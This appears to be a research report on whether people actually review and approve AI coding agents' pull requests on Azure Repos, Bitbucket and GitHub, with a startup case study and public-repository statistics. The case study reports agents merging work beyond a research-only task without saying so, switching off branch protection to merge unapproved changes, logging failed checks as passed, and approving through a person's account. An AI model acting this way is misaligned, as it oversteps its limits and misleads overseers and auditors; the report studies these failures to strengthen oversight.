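Copilot's desktop app gained support for Azure Repos in November 2026. The app's agents can create branches, commit changes and open pull requests (Hellem, 2026, *Azure DevOps integration with the GitHub Copilot app (public preview)*). A feature called Agent Merge can then respond to review comments, fix failing builds and merge the change when it is ready. Copilot can also find a high-priority task and start work from its description (Ramamurthy, 2026, *Azure DevOps and GitHub*).

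Neither announcement names the account that creates the pull request. It is probably the developer's account, since the developer connects the app to Azure Repos. In that case, Ana's vote wouldn't count. A team can check by having the app open a small pull request and looking at its creator.

Other agents can connect through Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps MCP Server April Update* (2026) announced that the hosted server had added a tool for voting on pull requests. The local version now accepts personal access tokens. If Ben's agent votes while signed in as Ben, Azure Repos will probably treat the vote as if he had cast it himself. Ben can reduce this risk by not giving his agent the voting tool.

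An outside review service may also act through a person's account. CodeRabbit's *How to fix "Failed to install repositories!" error on Azure DevOps* calls for a personal access token that can read, write and manage code. As with other agents, a token from a separate account is better than one from Ana's own.

### Whether a software account's vote counts

It is unclear whether a vote from a service identity, an account meant for software, counts toward the minimum. The best available evidence is one unanswered question on Microsoft's support site, *User assigned managed identity cannot approve pull-request on behalf of team* (Mathiasen, 2025). Mathiasen wanted a bot to approve pull requests automatically using a managed identity, an account that Azure manages for a program, but couldn't add the identity as a reviewer. When the identity tried to approve for a team it belonged to, Azure DevOps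 returned an error about voting for someone else.

That error shows only that the bot couldn't record a vote in the team's name, not what would happen if it voted in its own name. An ordinary user account operated by software may behave differently. As on GitLab, requiring reviewers from a group that contains only people avoids this uncertainty.

In Azure Repos, Copilot's reviewer "does not approve pull requests or block merges" (Hellem, 2026, *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos is generally available*), whereas GitHub lets administrators count Copilot's approvals. An Azure Repos branch policy can start a Copilot review of every new pull request, including drafts, but Ben still has to vote.

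Copilot's comments may delay a merge indirectly, because Azure Repos can require people to resolve all comments first, and Copilot's presumably count. But Agent Merge also responds to review comments, so one Copilot agent could write the fix, another could criticize it, and the first could then correct it. Ben's vote might be the only step that involves anyone besides Ana.

A lack of comments doesn't always mean that Copilot found nothing wrong. InfoQ's *Copilot Code Review Reaches Azure Repos* (2026) describes several limits during the public preview:

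- Copilot could review only pull requests with at most 100 changed files and no merge conflicts.
- It didn't review new commits unless someone asked.
- An organization could run only five reviews at once.

One customer also reported reviews that stalled for about an hour before Azure DevOps cancelled them. Microsoft confirmed the fault and said a fix was coming. Some of these limits may have changed since. But an agent can easily produce a pull request with more than 100 files, so Ben should check that a review finished before he relies on it.

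### Ana and Ben's votes in Azure Repos

Suppose the branch requires one approval, requestors can't approve their own changes, and every other option is off.

| Case | Does the vote count? | Setting that helps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the pull request as Ana, and Ana approves | No | None needed |
| The agent opens it from its own account, and Ana approves | Yes | A second required approval |
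| Ben approves, and the agent then pushes again | Yes, although Ben hasn't seen the new code | Reset all approval votes |
| Ben, or an agent using his account, pushes a correction and Ben then approves | Yes | The bar on the most recent pusher |
| Ben asks Ana's agent for a correction and then approves | Yes | A second required approval |

As on GitHub, a second required approval doesn't suit a two-person team. Ana and Ben would do better to have each agent open pull requests from the account of the person who started it. The pull request then looks as if a person wrote it, so the description should mention the agent.

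In the last row, no setting distinguishes the correction Ben requested from what Ana requested. Ana can read the new commit before the merge, as she can on GitHub.

### Bitbucket's merge checks

Bitbucket Cloud is Atlassian's hosted service, and Bitbucket Data Center is the version that companies run themselves. Both call their merge conditions merge checks, but a failed check has different consequences in each.

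On Bitbucket Cloud, a team can set merge checks for a minimum number of approvals, a minimum number from default reviewers, or no outstanding requests for changes, among other conditions. Bitbucket adds default reviewers to new pull requests automatically. According to Atlassian's *Suggest or require checks before a merge*, a team without the Premium plan gets only a warning if a check fails, and anyone who could otherwise merge still can. A Premium team can block the merge only if an administrator turns on "Prevent a merge with unresolved merge checks".

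Without Bitbucket Premium, a missing approval triggers a warning but doesn't block the merge. The warning is weaker protection against an agent's merge than against a person's. A person might see it and wait for the approval, but an agent that merges through Bitbucket's API may never load the page where it appears. The team can withhold merge permission from the agent's account, but people with merge permission will still be able to ignore the warning.

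Atlassian's *Checks for merging pull requests* describes checks on Bitbucket Data Center that block a merge. Since version 8.10, project administrators can stop repositories from changing a check, which deletes any custom settings for that check. A company can therefore prevent a team from relaxing a check when its agents produce more work than the team can review.

| Condition | Bitbucket Cloud | Bitbucket Data Center |
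|---|---|---|
| Result of a failed check | A warning, or a block on Premium with the setting on | A block |
| Minimum number of approvals | Available | Available |
| Approval from every reviewer | No equivalent check | Available |
| Successful builds | Available | Available |

Bitbucket Cloud users have requested the missing check in Atlassian's issue tracker (BCLOUD-14510). Atlassian's *Merge checks comparison between Bitbucket server vs Bitbucket cloud* says the request is in the backlog and suggests a workaround. A team can list the people it needs as default reviewers and require as many approvals as there are names. This works best if pull request authors aren't on the list. If Ana and Ben are the only default reviewers and the check requires two approvals, Ana's own pull request may never pass.

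Data Center's "All reviewers approve" check depends on who is listed as a reviewer, so if an agent adds only Ana, her approval could be enough. The team should combine this check with a minimum number of approvals and with default reviewers.

### Code owners and custom checks in Bitbucket

In 2021, a Bitbucket user asked on Atlassian's community site how to require approval from a particular group, such as the technical leads. People who replied recommended third-party apps. One, Code Owners for Bitbucket Cloud, lets a team define groups in a file, assign them to paths and check whether they have approved.

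Atlassian has since added code owners to Bitbucket itself. A team should test whether Bitbucket requires an owner's approval or only adds the owner as a reviewer. If it only adds the owner, the "All reviewers approve" check could make the approval mandatory on Data Center, but the approval might remain optional on Cloud.

Teams on Bitbucket Cloud can also write custom merge checks using Forge, Atlassian's platform for building apps. Such a check could require an approval from someone other than the person who started the agent, which would come closer to GitHub's requester rule than any built-in setting. The check would have to get that person's name from a source the agent can't edit, such as a record kept by the system that starts the agent, because the agent could change or omit a name in the pull request's description.

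### Atlassian's coding and review agents

Atlassian sells its AI developer tools as Rovo Dev, though it is renaming some of them. Its Jira Coding Agent can work from a task in Jira, Atlassian's planning tool. *自動化で Jira Coding Agent を使用する* (roughly, "Using Jira Coding Agent in automation"), from Atlassian, explains that an automated rule can have the agent write code and open a pull request, as a draft or ready for review.

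Whoever sets up the rule chooses a "session owner", who can be the person who connected the agent, the person who triggered the rule or the person assigned to the task. The run uses the session owner's credits, but Bitbucket may not list that person as the pull request's author. If Ana triggers the rule for a task assigned to Ben, the author could be Ana, Ben or an account belonging to the agent. The team should run the rule once and check who the author is before deciding who may approve.

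Atlassian's review agent, Code Reviewer (formerly Rovo Dev code review), works in Bitbucket and on GitHub. Atlassian says in a Q&A on its community site that the agent doesn't approve pull requests and that "a human reviewer has to do the final approval". On a Cloud plan without Premium, Bitbucket doesn't block a merge that lacks this approval, so Atlassian is relying on the team to get it.

Atlassian's Code Reviewer can compare a pull request with the requirements in a linked Jira task, according to *How Code Reviewer uses Rovo credits*. This could reveal that an agent forgot to handle refunds, but not that the task itself was mistaken, for example by asking for the wrong kind of rounding.

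Code Reviewer also skips some files that matter in agents' work. These include lock files, which record the exact versions of outside libraries, and everything in the `.rovodev` folder, where teams can keep instructions for the reviewer. If a coding agent weakens those instructions, Code Reviewer won't comment on the edit. A person should review changes to lock files and the `.rovodev` folder.

According to Atlassian's *Trigger a code review*, Code Reviewer runs by default only when the pull request's author starts it. This may be inconvenient if the author is a bot. An administrator can set it to run on every new pull request or on every commit. Running it on every commit uses more credits but makes more sense for an agent that keeps correcting its work.

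Some users have had trouble getting reviews. Modrušan (2026), in *"Code review failed" on most of PR review attempts*, reported in May that most automatic reviews in Bitbucket were failing, although the pull requests weren't too large and the team hadn't reached its usage limit. Another user, in *Rovo dev not doing anything as Bitbucket pull request review agent*, told the agent to create a task on the pull request at the start of every review, even if it found no problems, to prove that the review had run. These individual complaints don't show how common the failures are, but the second user's test is a good idea for any team that might mistake silence for a favourable review.

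### Ana and Ben's approvals in Bitbucket

Suppose Ana and Ben use Bitbucket Cloud on the Premium plan, which they have set to block merges until a pull request has one approval. If a coding agent opens the pull request through Ana's account, she can approve it, but an author's approval doesn't count toward the minimum, so Ben has to approve it too. If the agent has its own account, Ana's approval counts and she can merge without Ben's.

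The team could bring Ben into the review, whichever account the agent used, by making him a default reviewer and requiring one approval from the default reviewers. But this check might block Ben's own pull requests if he is the only default reviewer. With a third colleague, Carla, the team could list both Ben and Carla, so that either could review Ana's work and Carla could review Ben's. However, if Ben asked an agent with its own account to make a change, he could still approve it himself.

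If the agent pushes again after Ben approves, the team also needs Bitbucket's option to reset approvals when the branch changes.

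## Bashi AI: twelve weeks of merges approved through people's accounts

When an agent signed in to a person's account approves a pull request, GitHub records the approval as that person's. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) counts how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, every merge into the company's main branch had an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine library updates, 27% of those merges relied only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

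The study covers all 786 pull requests merged in Bashi's product repository between 21 July 2026, when the company created it, and 16 October. Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit sign, such as a co-author line naming an agent. The other 428 had no such sign but came from Manji's account, through which agents opened nearly all the pull requests. Another 63 came from a library update bot. The last 66 came from the engineers' accounts and had no sign of an agent, but the engineers also used agents and didn't always say so.

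### How the team and its agents worked

Bashi's software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds, whose analysts make the lending decisions. Manji and two engineers build it using Claude Code. Manji ran many agent sessions in parallel. One, the orchestrator, tracked the work and ran the merges. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Others wrote code and could start more agents, called workers, for single steps. All of them used Manji's GitHub login, which had administrator rights. The engineers ran their sessions under their own accounts.

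The approvals mattered to people outside the team because Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which assesses how a company protects its clients' data. The audit criteria are in the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) from the AICPA, an American accountants' institute. According to Manji, companies are expected to authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but review by two people isn't required. Bashi chose to use approval by someone other than the author as its evidence.

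GitHub's branch protection required this approval and a passing run of one check on the main and production branches. Until 27 September, administrators could merge without the approval, and they usually did. From 28 September to 2 October, the team followed the rule but suspended it for individual merges during urgent security work. From 3 October, the rule stayed on for everyone. Manji calls the time from 28 September onward the gated phase.

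### The test applied to each merge

An administrator can switch branch protection off and on again, so a merged pull request hasn't necessarily met the conditions. Manji therefore recomputed them from GitHub's records. For a pull request with head commit `h` that merged at time `t`, the test is:

```
passes   = approved AND checked

approved = an account other than the author's approved h before t
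checked  = the latest run of the required check on h to start before t
           succeeded, and also finished before t
```

The approval must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and dismissed approvals don't count. A check that starts after the merge doesn't satisfy the test, even if the check passes, because nobody could have relied on its result when merging. Manji also retrieved every attempt at each check, since GitHub's API returns only the latest by default and a rerun could hide an earlier failure. This took about a thousand read-only requests in total, so a team could easily repeat it every week.

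To find out who was using the accounts, Manji matched GitHub's events to saved transcripts of the agent sessions, which include the agents' commands. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the saved ones begin on 14 September, but they cover the whole gated phase. Manji checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand and found one wrong match, a merge that a different agent command had carried out.

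The results below leave out the library updates.

| Period | Merges | Approval on the merged commit | Passing check before the merge | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, into main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

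During setup, the tests had nearly always passed and the usual problem was a missing approval. In 264 merges, no account other than the author's had approved any version, and in 22 more the approval was for an earlier version.

The perfect score for main was expected, because GitHub was enforcing the same two conditions there. Manji's test is more useful for finding merges that GitHub's enforcement missed, and there were 24 of those in the gated phase.

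The test also doesn't show whether the required check covered the right things. On 8 October, Bashi added a test of its row-level security, the database rules that limit which records a user can see, but that test ran only after a merge. A change that exposed one client's documents to another could therefore have met both conditions and reached main before the security test caught it.

### The 71 approvals with no known decision-maker

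An engineer had to approve any pull request that Manji's sessions opened, because Manji's account was the author. The engineers' own pull requests usually went to Manji's account for approval. The 263 merges into main during the enforced period divide as follows.

| Account that opened the pull request | Account whose approval it relied on | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's | An engineer's | 185 |
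| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's, with signs of an agent's work | Manji's | 57 |
| An engineer's, without such signs | Manji's | 14 |

The last two rows add up to the 71 merges, or 27%, that relied only on Manji's account. Over the whole gated phase, that account approved 86 pull requests other than library updates, and an agent session submitted every approval. Most went through a script that approved only if all the checks on the latest commit had passed. Manji's account also made 317 of the 332 merges in that phase, and Manji traced all but seven of them to an agent.

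In the 57 merges with signs of an agent's work, one agent helped write the change and another submitted the approval, but GitHub's record shows one colleague approving another's work.

Manji decided on some of the approvals and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions with instructions to review the code critically. Both kinds look the same on GitHub, and Manji kept no record of who decided each one. The transcripts contain the session's own review, but they can't show whether Manji read the change. Nobody can now tell who decided each of the 71 approvals, and the number that no person considered could be small or large.

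The other 192 merges aren't a reliable sample of human review either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and one engineer reported using review agents. In 185 of those merges, Manji's sessions had also opened the pull request, so if Manji hadn't read the code, the engineer may have been the only person who could have read it. Bashi therefore can't show from its records that these merges had the two trusted persons SLSA requires.

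Extending GitHub's requester rule from Copilot to Claude Code wouldn't have prevented the 71 merges, because the engineers had presumably asked for these changes but the approvals came from Manji's account.

### Instructions to agents, and their power over the rule

On 19 August, a worker that was supposed only to do research and report back merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the worker's report.

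The team turned such lessons into standing corrections, kept in files for later sessions to read. It wrote 45 between 21 September and 8 October. Mechanisms enforced three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were only text, which a session might never receive. An AI model helped sort the corrections and no second person checked the result, so the exact split is uncertain, but text-only corrections clearly outnumbered enforced ones. Branch protection now stops a research agent from merging unapproved work into main, but the agent can still merge a pull request that someone has approved.

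Because Manji's login had administrator rights, the sessions could also change branch protection. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session exempted them again. That session and its workers then merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule about two hours later. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

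On 29 September a script suspended the approval requirement for a single merge and restored it ten seconds later. From the next day, scripts lifted the rule for administrators during individual merges, this time under a recorded emergency change. Of the 18 merges that failed the test in the transition period, 17 failed because of these suspensions, and the other went into a working branch that the rule didn't cover. Thirteen of the 17 were approved afterwards, and four never were.

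Emergency exceptions are normal in change control, and Manji expects an auditor to treat a late approval under a recorded procedure differently from no approval. The short suspensions are harder to defend as routine practice, because anyone who checked the settings a minute before or after one of these merges would have found the rule switched on.

Every protection change in the transcripts came from an agent session, but changes made on GitHub's website wouldn't appear in the transcripts. Bashi's GitHub plan didn't include API access to the audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from the transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write.

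This weakness is older than coding agents. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors, called it a common flaw to let engineers change branch rules whenever they like. Agents made these changes quick enough to repeat for each merge. A token without administrator permissions should have prevented the changes, even if the sessions had continued to act as Manji.

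### Failed checks recorded as passing

While the rule was suspended on 1 October, only Bashi's merge script checked test results, and it merged four pull requests that had not passed the required check. After a failed job was rerun, the script read a summary of the pull request's results instead of the required check on the head commit. It treated the tests as passed, and the change log listed all four pull requests as green. The required check had failed on three of them, and on the fourth, no run had started before the merge.

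The failing test depended on the date and was failing on main that day too, so the four changes may have been harmless. But an auditor who read only the change log would have believed all four had passed. The script now looks up the required check by name on the head commit and requires it to have succeeded. GitHub's own enforcement would also have blocked these merges if it had been on.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

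Agents often split a large change into a stack of pull requests, each building on the one below. The bottom pull request targets main, and each of the others targets the branch of the one below it. By 14 October, Bashi's agents had built a redesign of the product's front end as a stack of eight. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, each with a review of several hundred characters.

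The orchestrator then merged the upper seven pull requests in 58 seconds, starting from the top. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so that pull request's approval no longer matched its latest version, and the required check hadn't run on that version. Six of the seven merged in this state. Their checks started about 8 to 11 minutes later and all passed. GitHub didn't block any of the merges because Bashi had protected only the main and production branches.

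The combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, still had to enter main through the bottom pull request, where GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval. The engineer approved the new version about half an hour later, the required check passed, and the orchestrator merged it.

Manji doesn't count the six merges as violations, because the team had deliberately exempted working branches from the rule. That seems fair, since everything was approved and tested again before it reached main. But GitHub's history shows the technical lead making seven merges in under a minute, six of them on outdated approvals. The history can't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the eight separate reviews suggest.

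Manji proposes applying review and check rules to working branches if merges between them need evidence too. This would be awkward in a stack, where an agent also commits its own work to the branches that receive merges. Once a branch requires reviews, GitHub accepts changes to it only through an approved pull request, so the agent would need approval for every small correction.

GitHub's stacked pull requests fit better, though Manji's list of remedies doesn't include them. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) announced the feature on 30 July, eleven weeks before the incident. According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, every pull request in a stack must meet the rules of the branch at the bottom, normally main. That includes reviews, required checks and code owners' approval. GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* adds that the pull requests must merge from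 the bottom up, which rules out the order Bashi's orchestrator used.

The team would have to set up the chain as a GitHub stack, because in an ordinary chain the rules and checks often apply only to the bottom pull request. All the branches must also be in the same repository, and tools that merge through GitHub's API need to use a new method for stacks.

### What the engineers' reviews involved

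In the gated phase, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, about a quarter of the total, because the branch had changed since the review. New commits caused 26 of the dismissals, updates from main caused 29, and rebases or similar operations that rewrote the branch's history caused 51. All but one of the 84 pull requests got a new approval before merging. The exception, a production release during the security work, got its approval five hours after it merged.

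Dismissal worked as intended, but it made the engineers approve many pull requests twice. One engineer, whom Manji calls E1, said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". That is reasonable, but a reviewer who does it several times a day may come to put as little effort into diffs that have changed.

Manji asked E1 and the other engineer, E2, to rate three statements from 1 to 5.

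| Statement | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understand every changed line in pull requests that agents built | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewing them takes the same effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
| I know whether a person or an agent prepared a pull request opened from someone else's account | 2 | 3 |

E1 also has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks their findings, decides whether to block the change and reads the exact text of the review before it goes out. A person makes the decision, but bases it largely on an agent's reading. Manji points out that someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

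Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. E1 ran one new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated run. The author fixed it before the merge. E2 mentioned trying boundary values, which are inputs at the edge of what the code should accept. By the same reasoning, Ben would probably learn more about the invoicing fix by recalculating a few real invoices than by reading the diff again.

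E1 also approved two agent-built pull requests on 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, "with one precondition". Someone first had to fix a wrong figure that would otherwise pass as valid, a serious fault in software that lenders use to judge borrowers. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both pull requests without the fix. E1 later opened a separate pull request to correct the figure for one of them.

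Choosing "Request changes" instead would have blocked the merges. A condition written in an approval works only if whoever merges the change reads and acts on it.

Manji concludes that a team should state what a person's approval means. By E1's description, an approval at Bashi means that the engineer has checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but has not necessarily read every line. The Claude Code team is similarly frank, with Osmani, Lunt and Wang calling whether a person read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with it. Bashi's written rule required only an approval from a second account, so whoever was using the account decided what the approval meant.

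### Remedies in place and remedies still untested

Manji ends with a checklist of eight items, only one of which Bashi had in place during the study. The table combines the main items with the protections GitHub was already enforcing.

| Remedy | Status at Bashi | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Required approval and check on main, with no exemption for administrators | In place since 3 October | Both conditions held for all 263 merges |
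| Dismissal of outdated approvals | In place on main and production | Forced a new approval after the branch changed |
| Merge tools that read the required check by name | In place since the error on 1 October | Prevents the same false result |
| Manji's test, run regularly for each branch | Run once, for the study | Finds merges that GitHub's enforcement missed |
| Separate identities for agents, with approval from a code owner who is a person | Planned | A session's approval would no longer be enough |
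| Approval of the latest push by someone other than the pusher | Planned | Might have rejected some of the 71 approvals |
| A session identifier in every review and merge | Planned | Makes an agent's actions easier to trace |
| Rules for working branches, if merges there need evidence | Planned | Would cover merges within a stack |
| A log of every protection change, with who made it and why | Proposed | Would preserve the history that Manji had to reconstruct |

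Requiring approval from a human code owner is the most important untested remedy, because it directly addresses the 71 merges. It works only if the agents also lose access to Manji's login.

This remedy would also take people's time. The 71 merges took place over two weeks, so Manji would have had to review about five pull requests a day. The engineers already gave a median of 6.5 approvals each on the days they reviewed. They could take over some of Manji's share by reviewing each other's work, which accounted for only seven of the merges into main.

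A session identifier is weaker evidence because an agent can write anything in a review, including that Manji made the decision. Manji therefore wants the decision to come through a channel that agents can't use, such as an approval from an account no agent can access.

Before some of the 71 merges, Manji's account had updated the branch from main and so made the last push. It's uncertain how the rule about the latest push would apply to these merges, because Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub would count such an update as a push that needs someone else's approval.

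Three days after the study's cutoff, agents still acted through Manji's account, the working branches still had no protection, and the rule about the latest push was still off. The team had prepared its tests for a merge queue but hadn't turned the queue on. Bashi has good evidence of the problem but no evidence yet that separate identities solve it.

### How far the findings reach

The study describes three people and one repository, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the study with Claude's help. Manji manages the two engineers who answered the questions, which may have softened their criticism. Other companies may delegate far fewer or far more approvals, so the study doesn't show that 27% is typical.

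The counts are more trustworthy than those limits might suggest, because they come mainly from GitHub's records and are embarrassing to the person who published them. The missing transcripts from the engineers' computers may contain further approvals by agents, but they couldn't reduce the number that Manji's sessions submitted.

No auditor has yet judged the evidence. By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, which is where Manji expects an auditor to look. The approvals on those merges would appear to be the technical lead's. Bashi plans to disclose in its description for the auditor that agents submitted the approvals.

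Other companies are also unsure what auditors will accept. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance software company Vanta, a team considering AI review with no human approver for some changes asked how others had described this to their auditors. That team's auditor would at least know that a machine gave the approval. At Bashi, nobody, including the technical lead, can tell an auditor whether the lead made a particular decision.

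## Who reviews agent pull requests in public repositories

Researchers can see the reviews and merges in public repositories, but usually not the settings that governed them. In mid-2025, most agent pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded review by a second person. The share with such a review is higher in figures from 2026, at about 45% to 70%, depending on the projects and on who counts as a reviewer.

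### The AIDev dataset

Much of the evidence comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents from 116,211 GitHub repositories. Most studies use a subset with fuller records, made up of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark). The subset ends in July 2025, more than a year before GitHub let Copilot's approvals count.

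OpenAI's Codex produced 65% of the pull requests in the subset and Claude Code 1%, according to counts in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Overall percentages from AIDev therefore mostly describe how people used Codex in mid-2025.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, notes that Copilot and Devin had their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code opened pull requests through the account of the developer who started the agent. That developer was therefore the author of about 71% of the pull requests in the subset, and GitHub wouldn't have let them approve their own pull request.

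### Who merged the change, and who decided to

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, studied 29,585 merged or closed agent pull requests. For each one, they recorded which account made the first commit (the "initiator") and which merged the change (the "approver"). An account that merges a pull request without reviewing it still counts as the approver, which differs from GitHub's use of the term.

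An agent was the initiator at least 96% of the time with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while a person was the initiator at least 95.6% of the time with Codex and Claude Code. Chung and Hassan conclude that the first three agents take the initiative and the other two assist people. But some of this difference may come from the names on the commits. Asking Codex for a fix is much the same as assigning that fix to Copilot, but GitHub may record a person's name for the first and a bot's for the second.

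Automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those that merged. Chung and Hassan traced the history of each one and found that in 33 cases (61%), a person had reviewed and accepted the code before the bot merged it. For example, Ben might approve the invoicing fix, and a script with its own account might then merge it.

The other 21 merges had no recorded review. Someone may have configured a bot to merge anything that passed its tests, an administrator may have waived the rules once, or an agent may have made the decision. These cases look the same in the records, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 as the maximum number of merges that agents could have decided on their own.

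That limit covers only merges by accounts that look automated. At Bashi, agents carried out nearly all the merges through Manji's account, and Chung and Hassan's method would have counted those merges as human. Their finding that people keep control of merging therefore shows only whose accounts performed the merges.

Copilot's pull requests entered a review phase 90.3% of the time, while 76.5% of Codex's skipped it. But a request for review is enough to start that phase, and Copilot sends one automatically when it finishes a task, so the 90.3% may overstate how often its pull requests were actually reviewed. In 34 repositories that used both groups of agents, the difference in review partly reversed, so each project's own rules and habits probably matter too.

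### What counts as a review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined all 33,596 pull requests in the subset, merged and unmerged. They found no recorded review on 61.4%, comments from AI reviewers alone on 22.7%, and human participation in the remaining 15.9%.

Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so their method can miss real reviews. If Ben read the invoicing fix carefully and approved it without commenting, his review wouldn't count. The method can also count very thin reviews, such as a bare "LGTM" ("looks good to me") or an instruction telling an agent to fix a formatting error. Instructions to agents made up 28% of the human comments on agents' pull requests.

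Other definitions of review give quite different results for the same 33,596 pull requests. Russo found a formal review on 24.2%, and a review or comment from an account other than the author's on 39.7%. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) covers 25,264 of these pull requests and reports that nearly nine in ten were handled by one person each. All of its categories include at least one "reviewer", apparently because it also counts people who merged or closed a pull request.

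The low rates don't necessarily mean that projects treat agents more leniently than people. Duma and colleagues found that, in the same repositories, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those written by people. But among the pull requests that were reviewed, 25% of those written by people had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of those written by agents.

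Merge times suggest that many developers merged agent pull requests without seeking a colleague's opinion. Russo found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests in the subset were merged within six minutes. That is enough time for a developer to read a small fix, but rarely enough to find a colleague and have them read it too. In repositories where Russo could compare agent and human pull requests, 9.6% of those written by agents were merged within two minutes without any review or comment, compared with 2.9% of those written by people.

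One likely reason is that repository owners and members, who can often merge their own changes, start much of the agents' work. They launched 43.8% of the agent pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of the others.

### Whether the requester is a second person

Practice may have changed since the subset's figures were collected. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed 2,860 public repositories until February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the share for code written by people.

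However, some of the other 88% involved no second person, because Agarwal and colleagues also counted reviews in which the only person was the author. They therefore looked separately at who took part. The table gives the average project's figures for merged pull requests over the whole period, so its first row is higher than the rate for February 2026.

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
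|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the requester counts as the author, someone else reviewed about 25% of the agent pull requests, compared with 48% of those written by people. If the agent counts as the author and the requester as an independent reviewer, the share for agent pull requests rises to about 66%. Agents' code can therefore appear to get much less or much more independent review than people's code, depending on who counts as the author.

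Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The first reading is better for judging required approvals because it matches GitHub's rule for Copilot and GitLab's composite identity.

Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. Agent pull requests that changed tests merged without human review 69% of the time, compared with 25% for bug fixes. An agent can weaken a test to make faulty code pass, so skipping review of test changes is less safe than it may look.

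### Amplifying's figures for 2026

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers a more recent but much smaller sample of 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. All came from repositories that were owned by an organization or had at least 10 stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 55.7% of them. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) covers a second sample of 268 pull requests from 16 July to 14 August, and 45.5% of those had such a review.

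| Agent | Reviewed by a person, May–June | Reviewed by a person, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Jules | 37.5% | Not published |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| ZCode | Not included | 13.3% |

The gap between Copilot and Codex may partly come from the accounts they use to open pull requests. If Ana reviews a fix that Copilot opened as a bot, Amplifying counts her as a human reviewer. If Codex opens the same fix through her account, she is listed as the author, so her review isn't counted. Accounts can't explain the whole gap, because Devin also uses a bot account and its rate is close to Codex's. Copilot's automatic review requests may also raise its rate.

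The samples are too small to rank the agents with much confidence. Amplifying publishes rates for agents with as few as 10 pull requests from 8 of these repositories. Even the overall 55.7% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points if the sample were random. For comparison, GitHub reported more than 17 million agent pull requests in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

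Only the second sample includes ZCode, whose very low rate pulls down the overall rate, so the drop between samples doesn't show that developers became less careful over the summer. Amplifying also caps how many pull requests it takes from each agent, so the overall rate isn't weighted by how much work each agent does.

Amplifying can't identify an agent that works through a developer's login and leaves no public sign. It warns that missing activity means "invisible, not low usage". About two thirds of the agent pull requests at Bashi carried no explicit sign of an agent, so Amplifying could be missing many. AIDev has a similar limitation, because it identifies agents through bot accounts, labels and information in commits.

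Amplifying also states that a high merge rate with a low review rate means the agent merges its own work, but a developer may have read the change and merged it without leaving a review. Chung and Hassan found very few merges by automated accounts, although their data is a year older.

### Projects where review is common

Repositories connected to AI companies and other large organizations have much higher review rates. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 open-source AI repositories up to June 2026, counting only formal reviews by a person other than the author. About 80% of merged pull requests without signs of AI had such a review. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, or roughly 72%, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

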